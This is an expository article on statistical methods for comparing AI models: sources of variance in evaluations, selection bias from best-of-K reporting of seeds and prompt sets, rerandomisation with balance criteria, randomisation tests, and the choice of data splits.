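# Rerandomisation and selection bias in evaluation splits and seeds when comparing AI models

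## Sources of randomness and of selection bias in a model comparison

A comparison of two AI models is a statistical experiment in which a developer, government institute or academic group gives both models a test, scores the responses and reports the difference. Chance affects that difference because the testers use only some of the questions they could have asked, and because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Testers can also discard one random set of questions and draw another, or repeat a test and keep the better score. *Rerandomisation* means redrawing a random allocation of people or prompts to models until it meets a *balance criterion*, a rule fixed in advance and based only on facts known before the results. This can make a comparison more precise. *Selection bias* is the systematic error that arises when what the testers keep or report depends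 on the results.

### What the comparison estimates

Suppose a group wants to know which of two chatbots helps with harmful requests more often. It assembles 400 prompts, called *items*, that a safe model should refuse. Both models respond to every item, and a judge, either a person or another language model, labels each response safe or unsafe. The *unsafe-response rate* is the share of responses labelled unsafe. A *run* is one execution of a model on an item or on the whole test. If model A has an unsafe-response rate of 8% and model B has a rate of 10%, A looks safer by two percentage points.

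Those two points estimate a quantity called the *estimand*. Here it might be the difference in average unsafe-response rate over the whole population of harmful requests from which the 400 came. It might also be the difference on those 400 requests alone. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that somebody who cares only about one specific list of questions can ignore the chance involved in drawing it, though on most tests people care about the underlying ability. If the group is worried about a persistent attacker, the natural estimand is an *attack success rate* after, say, five attempts per goal.

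Reporting the best of several attempts instead of the average can change a score a great deal. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that, on a test of coding agents, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt and 52.9% when success on any of five attempts counted. Neither figure is biased. The best-of-five figure correctly measures success over five attempts, and it misleads only when someone presents it as the success rate for a single attempt.

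### Where chance enters

The *variance* of a result is its average squared distance from its mean over many hypothetical repeats of the draw. Its square root is the standard deviation, which is called the standard error when the result is an estimate, such as a rate. For a true rate p and N independently drawn items with one response each, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/N), which is 1.5 percentage points when p = 10% and N = 400.

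The standard error of 1.5 points has two sources. A different set of 400 prompts would have given a different rate, which Wang calls data noise. Running the same 400 prompts again would also have given a different rate, because a language model picks its words partly at random. Wang calls this prediction noise. The variances from the two sources add up to the total variance. A *seed* is the number that fixes a program's pseudo-random choices, and the *sampling seed* is the one that affects a model's responses. Suppose that prompts account for 0.05 of the total variance per item, 0.09, and sampling for the other 0.04. Ten responses per prompt would cut the sampling part to 0.004 and the standard error to about 1.2 points. A thousand responses per prompt would barely reduce the standard error further, because repeats don't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of prompts.

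In practice, prediction noise remains even when the temperature (the parameter that governs how random the word choice is) is set to zero. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agent set-ups ten times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The best and worst runs of the same set-up differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the spread persisted at temperature zero. Rounding in parallel hardware and the way servers batch requests can change an early word, after which the agent follows a different path.

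A *training seed* acts much earlier. It typically sets the network's initial weights and may also set the order of the training data, as Bethard (2022) explains in *We need to talk about random seeds*. Two training seeds therefore give two different models. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a check that varied only this seed and kept the data, recipe and benchmark constant. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the usual error bar for a benchmark of 1,000 items, which was ±3.4 points. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports a different ordering. In its experiments, which varied each source separately over 200 seeds, resampling the data mattered more than initial weights, data order or any other random element of training.

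If the judge is a language model, its verdicts also vary randomly. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports that resampling the tested models' responses contributed 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as resampling the judges' verdicts. According to the paper, this ratio probably depends on the number of judges and the detail of the scoring rubric, so a single judge applying a vague definition of "unsafe" could well contribute a larger share of the variance.

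*Allocation*, the assignment of people, prompts or tasks to the models under comparison, adds randomness only when the models are not all tested on the same items. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user of Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, submits a prompt and votes between the responses of two anonymous models. Each prompt reaches only two of the many models, so a model may by luck receive easier prompts. Most safety tests avoid this with a *paired comparison*, in which every model gets the same items and the testers take the difference in scores on each item. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang puts the smallest reliably detectable difference between two typical models at about 11 points without pairing, and at 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated responses.

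A formula in *Memory or a Clock* (2026), a study of game-playing networks, puts most of these sources together. With S training seeds, N items and R runs per seed and item, the variance of the average score is

σ²(seed)/S + σ²(item)/N + σ²(seed × item)/(S·N) + σ²(sampling)/(S·N·R).

The third term allows for some items being easier for a model trained with one seed than for a model trained with another. Only S divides the first term, so testing on ten thousand prompts does not show how the training recipe would perform under another seed. If the estimand concerns one released model, the first term drops out because the model will not be retrained.

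Some choices, such as the temperature or the scoring method, are not random, so adding items or runs does not average out their effect. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that testers either average over several combinations of these choices or report how much the result varies between them.

### Choosing before the results and choosing after them

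Suppose the testers draw five sets of 400 prompts from a large bank and plan to use one. They could choose the set whose mix of topics is closest to the bank's. Because they look only at the prompts, a model's luck on a set doesn't affect whether they choose it. With a suitable balance criterion, choosing this way leaves the expected result unchanged and may reduce the variance.

The testers could also run the model on all five sets and report only the one with the lowest unsafe-response rate. This is *best-of-K* reporting, which means publishing the most favourable of K draws. The draws can be prompt sets, seeds, runs, model variants or *splits* (divisions of a dataset into parts for training, validation and testing). The testers again pick one of the same five sets, but now they pick it because the model happened to do well on it.

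Selection bias can arise without anyone intending it. A tester who repeats a run because the score "looked off", but would have kept an equally odd score in the other direction, has chosen by the results. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequence for developers who tune prompts on benchmark items. Which candidate looked best on this sample is a different question from how the tuning procedure will perform on fresh data. The two questions coincide only when the developer fixes the system before seeing any results.

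Picking a prompt set or sampling seed by its result raises the reported score without improving the model, whereas picking among training seeds or model variants selects a different model, and part of its lead may be real. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the Arena before releasing Llama 4, under a policy that let certain providers publish only the scores they liked. The best variant may have been better than the others, but its published score would still tend to overstate how good it was.

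### The expected best of K draws

Statisticians can say how large the overstatement is. Tan, Simon and Witten (2014), in *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation Under Dependence*, define the selection bias of a ranked estimate as the average gap between that estimate and the true value of the same candidate. In the simplest case all K candidates have the same true value μ, and their results vary independently around it in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of the K then averages

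μ ± e_K · σ,

with a plus where high scores are good and a minus where low ones are.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) derives the case K = 2. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the absolute difference between them. The errors of the two results sum to zero on average, so the expected value of the larger error is half the average absolute difference. The difference between two independent normal errors has standard deviation σ√2, and its average absolute size is √(2/π) times that. Half of that size is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. Larger K requires numerical tables, which give e_K as about 1.16 for K = 5, 1.54 for K = 10 and 1.87 for K = 20. Because e_K grows slowly, most of the bias comes from the first few extra draws. For 27 equally good variants, e_K would be about 2.0.

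Suppose a model has a true unsafe-response rate of 10%, and its developer tests it on five independent sets of 400 prompts. The standard error on each set is 1.5 points, so the lowest of the five results averages 10 − 1.16 × 1.5, or about 8.3%. An equally safe rival tested on one such set averages 10%. Compared with the developer's lowest result, the rival looks worse by 1.7 points on average. It looks worse in five comparisons out of six (ignoring ties), because its result is equally likely to rank anywhere among the six.

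| Prompt sets tried (K) | Average of the lowest rate | Chance that an equal rival, tested once, looks worse | How often a nominal 95% interval around the lowest rate contains 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 50% | 95% |
| 2 | 9.2% | 67% | 95% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 83% | 88% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 91% | 78% |
| 20 | 7.2% | 95% | 60% |

These figures use the normal approximation, which is reasonable here because about 40 unsafe responses are expected per set. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) prove an upper bound on the overstatement that holds for independent errors with any distribution. When all K results have the same standard error, the bound is √((K−1)/2) standard errors. For K = 5 that is 1.41, compared with 1.16 under the normal approximation. In very small tests, the normal figure can be much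 too high. With eight items per candidate and accuracies all above 95%, it predicted an overstatement of nearly 8 points, when the real one was between 2.1 and 2.4. It would probably also be too high for a test with few prompts and very rare violations.

None of this is specific to AI. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in decision analysis, where people rank alternatives by estimated value.

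### Why correlated draws do less harm

The calculation assumed five independent prompt sets. Suppose instead that the developer runs the model five times on the same 400 prompts, changing only the sampling seed, and again reports the lowest rate. If the prompts happen to be hard, they are hard in all five runs. This shared error shifts every result by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which run has the lowest rate. Selection bias therefore comes only from the error that differs between runs.

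Tan and colleagues show that correlation between candidates' errors multiplies the selection bias by √(1−ρ), if the candidates are equally good and their errors are normal with the same correlation ρ between every pair. With the earlier split of the variance, 0.05 from prompts and 0.04 from sampling, ρ is about 0.56 and the factor is about two thirds. The lowest of five runs then averages 8.8% instead of 8.3%. At ρ = 1, all the runs have the same error, so choosing the lowest adds no bias.

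Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effect on eight configurations of a single language model, which differed in temperature and prompting style, using questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU-Pro. When all eight shared the same 64 items, the winner's score overstated its true accuracy by 3.09 points on average. When each configuration received its own eight items, for the same total of 64, the overstatement was 18.87 points. Correlation does not explain the whole gap, since cutting the sample from 64 items to eight also raises each standard error by a factor of 2.8. Whatever the cause, sharing items is the better choice for a tester with a fixed budget. With shared items, the chosen configuration was on average only 0.44 points less accurate than the best one available, so most of the error was in the winner's reported score rather than in the choice of winner.

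### Why the error bar does not help

The standard error formula uses the rate and the number of items, but not K, the number of sets drawn. A developer who reports the lowest of five rates, 8.3% on 400 prompts, will therefore compute the same standard error, 1.4 points, as a tester who drew one set and happened to get 8.3%. The developer's interval is about the right width for a single draw, but it tends to be too low because it is centred on the lowest rate. With twenty sets, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 60% of the time, as the table shows.

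When the candidates' true values are equal, a larger test reduces the selection bias but not its ratio to the standard error. *Valuing Winners* explains that both shrink in proportion to 1/√N. With 1,600 prompts per set, the standard error halves to 0.75 points and the bias falls from 1.7 points to 0.9. When the candidates differ, the bias builds up while several models are still in contention and becomes negligible once a leader has emerged, according to *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026). This can help people choosing among models, but not people choosing among prompt sets for one model, because every set has the same true rate and no leader can emerge.

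Repeating the procedure would not reveal the problem either. The lowest of five results has a standard deviation of about 1.0 point, compared with 1.5 points for a single result, so a second team that followed the same procedure would probably also get about 8.3% and mistake the agreement for confirmation. If the developer had averaged the five results instead, the same 2,000 responses would have given an expected rate of 10% with a standard error of 0.7 points.

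## Redrawing an unbalanced random allocation

Testers can redraw an allocation only when different models get different people or different prompts, which doesn't happen in a paired comparison. A developer might hire 100 red-teamers, people who try to provoke prohibited responses, and give 50 model A and 50 model B. In a trial of whether chatbots help novices with a dangerous task, each participant might work with only one model. A tester with a small budget might divide a set of prompts between two models instead of running them all on both. One model may then get the weaker red-teamers or the easier prompts by chance.

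Random allocation often produces uneven groups. Suppose the developer knows ten facts, or *covariates*, about each red-teamer, such as age, years of experience and score on a screening test. Morgan and Rubin (2012), who gave rerandomisation its first formal theory, calculate that with ten independent covariates the chance of at least one "significant" difference between the groups at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Larger groups do not remove the problem, because as the groups grow, the differences between them and the error bar on the result shrink at the same rate.

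### The six steps

Morgan and Rubin set out the procedure as follows.

1. Collect the covariates of every unit (here, every red-teamer).
2. Fix a balance criterion.
3. Allocate the units to the groups at random.
4. Check the criterion. If the allocation fails, go back to step 3.
5. Run the experiment with the first allocation that passes.
6. Analyse the results with a randomisation test that uses only allocations that meet the same criterion.

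Rerandomisation requires the full list of units before the experiment starts. Prompts arrive one at a time on Chatbot Arena, so the organisers have no complete allocation to inspect. They would need one of the methods that medical researchers use when patients enrol over months.

For step 2, Morgan and Rubin recommend the *Mahalanobis distance*, a single number for how far apart two groups are on all covariates together. For two groups of n/2 units each, it is

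M = (n/4) · d′ S⁻¹ d,

where d lists the differences between the group means, one per covariate, and S is the covariance matrix of the covariates. With one covariate, M is the squared difference divided by the variance that random allocation gives to that difference. With several uncorrelated covariates, M is the sum of such terms. If covariates are correlated, the inverse matrix S⁻¹ corrects for the overlap, so that age and years of experience don't count the same imbalance twice.

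Suppose the developer uses two uncorrelated covariates, experience and screening score. In the first draw, the group means differ by 1.5 standard errors on experience and 0.5 on score, so M = 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. The developer redraws whenever M exceeds a threshold a. Over all random allocations, M approximately follows the χ² distribution with k degrees of freedom, where k is the number of covariates. This is the distribution of a sum of k squared independent standard normal variables. The developer can therefore choose the *acceptance probability* p_a, the share of allocations that should pass, and calculate a from it. For k = 2 and p_a = 10%, a is about 0.21. The first draw's M of 2.5 is well above this, so the developer redraws.

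Finding an acceptable allocation takes 1/p_a draws on average, or ten in this case. *Does Rerandomization Help Beyond Covariate Adjustment?* (Ribeiro Junior and Branson, 2025) gives 1% and 0.1% as common choices of p_a.

Some experimenters instead set a separate limit for each covariate, though Morgan and Rubin warn that this can make some combinations of covariates less balanced than a single random draw would. If one covariate matters much more than the rest, experimenters can set a stricter limit on it. With more than two models, they can check balance between every pair, but Ribeiro Junior and Branson describe the general theory for that case as underdeveloped.

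### The randomisation test

The test in step 6 starts from the hypothesis that the choice of model makes no difference to any red-teamer's result. If that were true, each red-teamer would have had the same result in the other group, so the analyst can calculate the difference in means that any other allocation would have produced. The analyst draws thousands of new allocations, discards those that fail the criterion, and calculates the difference for each of the rest. The p-value is the share of these differences that are at least as large in absolute value as the observed difference. To get a confidence interval, the analyst assumes that the effect is the same for every red-teamer, repeats the test for a range of effect sizes, and keeps the values that the test does not reject.

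The test is valid for any criterion, in both small and large samples, because it repeats exactly what the experimenters did. It can take a lot of computing, since an analyst who wants 10,000 acceptable allocations has to generate about a million when p_a = 1%. Ribeiro Junior and Branson describe faster methods. One of them swaps pairs of units between the groups until the allocation passes, and its developers found it about 20 times faster than redrawing the whole allocation each time.

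The criterion must also leave enough allocations to choose from. With 100 red-teamers there are about 10²⁹ ways to form two equal groups, so accepting only 0.1% of them still leaves 10²⁶. With eight red-teamers there are only 70 ways, and accepting 10% leaves six or eight. The two-sided p-value could not then fall below about 0.25, however large the difference between the models, because an allocation and its mirror image (the same split with the models exchanged) give differences of equal size. Morgan and Rubin advise caution when few allocations are acceptable, for example fewer than 1,000.

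### Why the estimate stays unbiased

Discarding most allocations does not bias the comparison if the two conditions in Morgan and Rubin's Theorem 2.1 hold. The groups must be equal in size, and the criterion must be symmetric, which means that if an allocation passes, it also passes with the two models exchanged. The Mahalanobis distance M is symmetric because exchanging the models reverses the sign of every difference in d, which leaves the squares and products that M depends on unchanged.

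To prove the theorem, let W_i equal 1 if unit i gets model A and 0 if it gets model B. Let y_i(A) and y_i(B) be the results that unit i would produce with each model. The experiment reveals only one of these results for each unit. The estimand τ is the average of y_i(A) − y_i(B) over all n units, and the estimate is the mean result in group A minus the mean result in group B.

Every allocation is as likely to come up in the initial draw as its mirror image. Under a symmetric criterion, both pass or both fail. Among the allocations that pass, unit i therefore gets model A exactly half the time, so the expected value of W_i is 1/2 for every unit. Each group has n/2 members, so the expected value of the estimate is

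Σ ½·y_i(A)/(n/2) − Σ ½·y_i(B)/(n/2) = (1/n) Σ [y_i(A) − y_i(B)] = τ.

The proof does not require normal distributions or any relationship between covariates and results. It also applies to characteristics that nobody measured. Even if the developer has no data on patience, for example, the two groups have equal patience on average over the acceptable allocations. The proof does assume that a unit's result doesn't depend on which model the other units get. Red-teamers who pass successful attacks to one another would violate this assumption, so the developer should keep them apart during the test.

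If the groups are unequal in size, the estimate can be biased even under a symmetric criterion. Morgan and Rubin give an example with three units, which could be red-teamers with 0, 1 and 2 years of experience. A red-teamer scores 1 for obtaining an unsafe response and 0 otherwise.

| Red-teamer | Years of experience | Result with model A | Result with model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
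| First | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The true average difference is 1/3. Suppose the criterion accepts an allocation only if both groups have the same mean experience. Then the second red-teamer must be alone in one group. If that group gets model A, its mean result is 1 and the other group's is 1/2. If it gets model B, its mean result is 0 and the other group's is again 1/2. The estimated difference is 1/2 either way, which is too high because the second red-teamer's result counts as much as the other two combined.

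A developer who wants 75 red-teamers on a new model and 25 on an old one can avoid this bias by forming four groups of 25, redrawing until all four are balanced, and then merging three of them, as Morgan and Rubin suggest. The precaution matters less in large samples. Ribeiro Junior and Branson report that under a symmetric criterion the bias disappears as the sample grows, even with unequal groups.

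### How much precision redrawing adds

Redrawing can remove only the part of the error that comes from the covariates. Let R² be the share of the variance in results within a group that a linear combination of the covariates explains. Under a single random draw, a share R² of the estimate's variance comes from imbalance in the covariates, and the remaining 1 − R² comes from everything else. Redrawing multiplies the first part by a factor v_a and leaves the second part alone, so the variance of the estimate falls by the fraction

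(1 − v_a)R², where v_a = P(χ²_{k+2} ≤ a) / P(χ²_k ≤ a).

The factor v_a comes from the distribution of M. Before any redrawing, M is the sum of the squares of k standard normal variables. Each square averages 1, so M averages k. Keeping only draws with M ≤ a reduces that average to k·v_a. The k squares are interchangeable, so each now averages v_a.

With two covariates, an acceptance probability of 10% and R² = 0.5, the threshold a satisfies P(χ²₂ ≤ a) = 1 − e^(−a/2) = 0.1, so a = 0.2107. For four degrees of freedom, P(χ²₄ ≤ a) = 1 − e^(−a/2)(1 + a/2) = 0.0052. The ratio v_a is therefore 0.0052/0.1 = 0.052. The variance falls by (1 − 0.052) × 0.5, or 47%, and the standard error falls by 27%. To get the same precision from a single random draw, the developer would need about 190 red-teamers instead of 100.

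The next table repeats the calculation for other acceptance probabilities, again with R² = 0.5, so the variance can fall by at most 50%.

| Acceptance probability | Draws needed on average | Fall in variance with 2 covariates | Fall in variance with 10 covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 35% | 17% |
| 10% | 10 | 47% | 31% |
| 1% | 100 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% | 44% |

With two covariates, accepting fewer than 10% of allocations brings almost no further benefit. With ten, the same acceptance rate balances each covariate less well because it has to limit more differences at once. Adding a covariate is therefore worthwhile only if it raises R² enough to make up for the weaker balance on the others. Covariates unrelated to the results add nothing to R² and worsen the balance on the useful ones.

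Morgan and Rubin derived the formula assuming equal-sized groups, normally distributed means and the same effect on every unit. *Asymptotic Theory of Rerandomization in Treatment-Control Experiments* (Li, Ding and Rubin, 2016) shows that in large samples the variance still falls without these assumptions, using a slightly more general definition of R².

### Why ordinary standard errors become too wide

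The usual standard error for a difference between two groups depends on the spread of results within each group and does not account for the draws that the experimenters discarded. In the example with two covariates, the true standard error is 27% smaller than the usual formula gives, so an interval labelled 95% would contain the true difference about 99% of the time.

Redrawing also raises the calculated uncertainty slightly, when it should lower it. If the models are equally good, the total spread of the 100 results is the same under every allocation. Balanced groups tend to have means that are closer together, so more of the total spread lies within the groups, where the usual formula counts it as uncertainty. With 100 red-teamers this effect is tiny, because chance differences between the two group means account for only about 1% of the total spread.

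An interval that is too wide can make a safety test miss a real difference. Suppose model B is worse than model A by two of the usual standard errors. The usual test detects the difference about 52% of the time, whether the allocation was drawn once or redrawn. After redrawing, a test that allows for the redrawing detects it about 79% of the time. A developer who redraws but applies the usual test gives up nearly all of this gain.

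The randomisation test avoids this problem, but it relies on the strong hypothesis that no individual result would change. As an alternative for large samples, Li and colleagues show that the error of the estimate is a weighted sum of two independent parts. One is an ordinary normal variable with weight √(1−R²). The other, with weight √R², is a normal variable with its tails cut off, because the criterion excludes badly unbalanced draws. An analyst can simulate this sum and use its percentiles in place of the usual 1.96.

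In *A Comparison of Methods of Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2019), Zhang and Johansson compared this approach with several others in a large simulation. The alternatives included regression and a Bayesian method, which fits a model of the results given the covariates and uses it to estimate the result each unit would have had in the other group. They concluded that some of the alternatives work better in small or moderate samples.

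### A rule that favours one model

Suppose a developer has 400 prompts and randomly assigns 200 to its own model A and 200 to a rival, model B. Half of the 400 prompts are hard, and each model responds unsafely to 30% of them. The other half are easy, and each model responds unsafely to 5% of them. The models are equally safe, with a true unsafe-response rate of 17.5%. The developer checks the random allocation and redraws it if A has more hard prompts than B. If B has more, the developer sees no problem and keeps the allocation.

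In a single draw, A gets an average of 100 hard prompts, with a standard deviation of 5. The one-sided rule keeps only draws in which A gets 100 or fewer, about 54% of the total. In those draws, A gets 96.3 hard prompts on average and B gets 103.7. Each extra hard prompt in a group of 200 raises the expected unsafe-response rate by 0.25/200, or 0.125 percentage points. The unsafe-response rate therefore averages 17.0% for A and 18.0% for B, a gap of about 0.9 points in A's favour before rounding.

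The comparison is biased even though the developer could have written this rule down in advance and the rule uses no results. The rule breaks the symmetry condition, because swapping A and B in an accepted allocation usually produces one that the rule rejects. As a result, a hard prompt goes to A only 48% of the time, and the step in the proof that sets the average of every W_i to 1/2 no longer holds.

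A bias of 0.9 points is about a quarter of the 3.8-point standard error of the difference, so nobody would notice it in one test. As with best-of-K reporting, more prompts would shrink both figures in proportion. If the developer applied the same rule in twenty separate comparisons and averaged them, the standard error would fall to about 0.85 points but the bias would remain at 0.9. A longer search would also increase the bias. If the developer drew 100 allocations and kept the one that gave A the fewest hard prompts, A would look safer by about 3.1 points.

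A randomisation test would keep its false-positive rate if the analyst applied the same one-sided rule to the simulated allocations, because the simulated differences would also centre on 0.9 points in favour of A. The test would not correct the published difference, which would still be wrong on average.

A symmetric rule removes the bias. The developer could redraw whenever either model has more than 102 hard prompts, which would accept about 38% of draws. It would be simpler to randomly assign each model exactly 100 hard and 100 easy prompts, which statisticians call *blocking*. Neither method improves precision much here, because difficulty explains only about 11% of the variance in the results. Exact balance reduces the standard error from 3.8 points to 3.6. Most of the variance comes from whether a model happens to respond unsafely to a given prompt, which no allocation can balance.

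Blocking works well with a few covariates that each have a few categories. With ten covariates, most combinations would contain one red-teamer or none. Morgan and Rubin recommend blocking on the most important covariates and redrawing to balance the others.

### The dispute over redrawing

Statisticians have argued over redrawing since the 1920s. Ronald Fisher, who made randomisation a standard part of experimental design, wrote in 1926 that most experimenters would be shocked by how unequally a random draw distributes plots of land. He still defended random allocation against William Gosset, the brewery statistician who published as "Student". Gosset preferred deliberately balanced arrangements and thought that randomising usually increased the error. In a paper published in 1938, after his death, he called it "pedantic" to continue with an arrangement already known to be likely to mislead.

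Fisher objected in print that if experimenters use only balanced arrangements, the real error falls while the calculated error rises, and the standard tests no longer have their stated properties. In conversation he seems to have been willing to redraw. Donald Rubin recalled telling his adviser, William Cochran, about an experiment with an unlucky allocation. Cochran first asked why he hadn't blocked on the unbalanced variable, then said he had once put the same problem to Fisher, who replied that he would of course rerandomise if the experiment had not started. This is Rubin's recollection of Cochran's recollection, but Leonard Savage documented a similar conversation of his own with Fisher in 1962.

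Fisher's two positions are compatible if the analysis accounts for the redrawing. Morgan and Rubin accept that redrawing makes standard tests too cautious, and they respond by using the randomisation test, which was not practical for large experiments before computers.

Morgan and Rubin cite the philosophers Peter Urbach (1985) and John Worrall (2010) on the danger of relying on pure randomisation to balance covariates. In the passage they quote from Worrall, the recommendation after finding an imbalance is to randomise again "in the hope that this time no baseline imbalances will occur". Rubin had advised experimenters in 2008 to keep rerandomising "until satisfied".

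Advice in this form leaves the decision to the experimenter, and Morgan and Rubin concede that the remaining criticisms apply to such redrawing. An exact randomisation test is impossible because nobody can replay a decision that had no rule. An experimenter who judges each draw by eye may also be quicker to object when the favoured model is at a disadvantage, which amounts to the one-sided rule even if nobody chose it. The practice is hard to detect from outside. Citing a study of development economists, Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) write in *A Theory of Experimenters* that many researchers redraw without reporting it. A written criterion and a saved log of the draws would let an outside reviewer check what happened.

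An experimenter who wants balance could skip the random draw and use the most balanced allocation a computer can find. In 1998 two medical researchers, Treasure and MacRae, proposed that if randomisation is the gold standard, minimising the differences between groups should count as the platinum standard. The main objection concerns unmeasured factors. Suppose a criterion is so strict that only one allocation and its mirror image pass. By Theorem 2.1, the estimate is still unbiased. But if the more patient red-teamers happen to be together in one of these allocations, they are also together in the other. Their patience then makes the estimate too high in one allocation and too low by the same amount in the other.

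Banerjee and colleagues worked out how strict a balance requirement can be before it undermines randomisation. In their model, an experimenter uses the results to choose between two policies and must satisfy a sceptical audience with differing prior beliefs. For any fixed allocation, some member of the audience can hold beliefs under which that allocation is badly flawed, and a larger sample does not help. Randomisation protects against all such beliefs at once. If the experimenter draws K allocations of N units and uses the most balanced, the expected loss compared with always choosing the better policy is at most 2√(ln K / N). This bound grows very slowly with K, rising by a factor of only √2 from 100 draws to 10,000. The protection fails when the number of draws is exponential in N, because the experimenter then gets nearly the same allocation every time.

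They suggest two rules of thumb, which they describe as subjective. The experimenter can draw at most 100 allocations, or N if that is smaller, and use the most balanced. Or the experimenter can choose at random among the 5% most balanced allocations. With 100 draws, the best one falls in the top 5% more than 99% of the time, so the two rules are similarly strict. Both are safer than an absolute target such as "no difference above 0.01 standard errors", which may exclude almost every allocation without the experimenter realising it.

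Their bound on the loss holds however the experimenter chooses among the K draws, even if the choice favours one side. It limits the harm from bad decisions but does not make the estimate unbiased, so testers who want to publish the size of a difference also need the symmetry condition.

Some statisticians allow stricter rules. Li and colleagues suggest an acceptance probability as low as 0.1% in large samples, though they warn against keeping only the allocations with the smallest distance. The question is still open, and Ribeiro Junior and Branson list several recent contributions, including work by Adam Kapelner and co-authors on a criterion meant as insurance against failed experiments. For the comparison with two covariates, the choice hardly matters, because a 10% rule already gives nearly all of the available precision and leaves plenty of allocations.

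### Adjusting for covariates in the analysis

A developer can also accept the first random draw and correct for imbalance afterwards. *Covariate adjustment* means fitting a regression that predicts results from the covariates and using it to estimate what the difference would have been with balanced groups. Ribeiro Junior and Branson explain that in large samples, if both methods use the same covariates and the criterion is strict, the simple difference in means after redrawing is as precise as the regression estimate after a single draw. With a large sample, redrawing adds no precision for an analyst who will adjust for every covariate in the criterion.

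Regression loses some precision in smaller samples because it has to estimate its coefficients from the same data. A formula that Morgan and Rubin take from earlier work by David Cox gives the reduction in variance from regression as R² − (M/n)(1 − R²). With ten covariates, M averages 10 in a single draw. For R² = 0.5 and 100 red-teamers, regression reduces the variance by 45%, compared with 40% for redrawing at an acceptance probability of 1%. With 40 red-teamers, regression reduces it by about 38%, slightly less than redrawing does. Redrawing first and then adjusting would reduce it by about 49% with 100 red-teamers and 47% with 40, because redrawing lowers M before the regression.

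Ribeiro Junior and Branson tested redrawing combined with covariate adjustment in simulations with 100 to 10,000 units, ten strongly correlated covariates and an acceptance probability of 1%. Redrawing first did not make linear regression on all ten covariates more precise. The formula predicts that it reduces the variance by about 7% at 100 units, which they could easily have missed with 1,000 simulated allocations per design. Redrawing did improve precision in the smaller samples when they adjusted with a random forest, a flexible machine-learning method. This is probably because a forest trained on few units captures the relationship imperfectly and leaves some imbalance uncorrected, which redrawing can reduce.

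The gains were clearest in a setting where the covariates explained about 95% of the variance in results. They were much smaller in a non-linear setting, where a linear combination of the covariates explained about 35%. A test that scores individual responses as safe or unsafe would probably be closer to the non-linear setting, or show even smaller gains.

Redrawing helps more when the analyst will not have all the covariates. For example, the organisers of a red-teaming exercise may know each participant's employment history but withhold it from outside analysts for privacy. Suppose the full set of covariates explains 50% of the variance and the analysts' subset explains 20%. The withheld covariates then explain (0.5 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2), or 37.5%, of the variance that remains after adjustment, and redrawing on the full set can remove nearly all of that portion. If a useful covariate becomes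 available only after the allocation, the analyst can only adjust for it.

Adjustment also allows a form of best-of-K reporting. Ten covariates give 1,024 possible subsets to adjust for, and someone could try them all and report the one with the smallest p-value. Ribeiro Junior and Branson describe a theoretical result by Lu and Ding (2025) about this search. After a single random draw, the search produces false positives at least as often as the nominal rate, even in large samples. If the experimenters redrew the allocation until it met a very strict balance criterion on all the covariates, the rate stays at or below the nominal level.

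The search fails because the regression has almost nothing to correct when the groups are balanced, so all subsets of the covariates give nearly the same estimate. With ten covariates and an acceptance probability of 1%, the average squared gap between the unadjusted and the fully adjusted estimate falls to about a fifth of its usual size. In the simulations, estimates from linear regression, random forests and neural networks also moved closer together, though less so in the non-linear setting. Lu and Ding's result covers only the choice of covariates in a linear regression, and Ribeiro Junior and Branson did not measure false positives from such a search in their own simulations. A developer who redraws should therefore still name the regression and its covariates before the test begins.

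## Choosing a split or a smaller set of test items

When every model is tested on the same items, testers still choose those items, although they have no allocation of items to models to redraw. A developer training a model must split the data into training and test sets. A group comparing finished chatbots may own 5,000 harmful prompts but have money to run only 400. Both can choose before they see any of the models' results, and their choice can still affect which model scores highest.

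### Standard, random and shifted splits

For a long time, researchers in language processing compared systems on a *standard split*, one division of a dataset that everybody reuses. In English part-of-speech tagging, where a program labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on, they usually used a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, training on sections 0 to 18, tuning on 19 to 21 and testing on 22 to 24. Reusing one split makes published scores comparable, but it lets a whole field tune its systems to the same few thousand sentences.

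In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) tested whether the published ranking of six taggers depended on the standard split. On that split they reproduced the ranking, and every difference between two taggers was statistically significant. They then retrained and tested all six on 20 random splits of the same proportions. The ranking held except between the Stanford tagger and LAPOS. The Stanford tagger had beaten LAPOS by 0.13 percentage points on the standard split, but it was significantly better on only one of the 20 random splits. On a re-annotated version of the data, it was never significantly better and was worse on 14 of the 20 splits.

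The count of one in 20 overstates the problem because Gorman and Bedrick used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each split had to pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, and a small but real advantage could easily miss that threshold. The 14 reversals are better evidence that the Stanford tagger's lead depended on the particular split. Gorman and Bedrick recommended that anyone claiming a new best system also test it on random splits with this correction. A follow-up by Szymański and Gorman (2020) proposed a Bayesian comparison across several datasets, which estimates how likely one system is to outperform another and how likely the two are to be practically equivalent.

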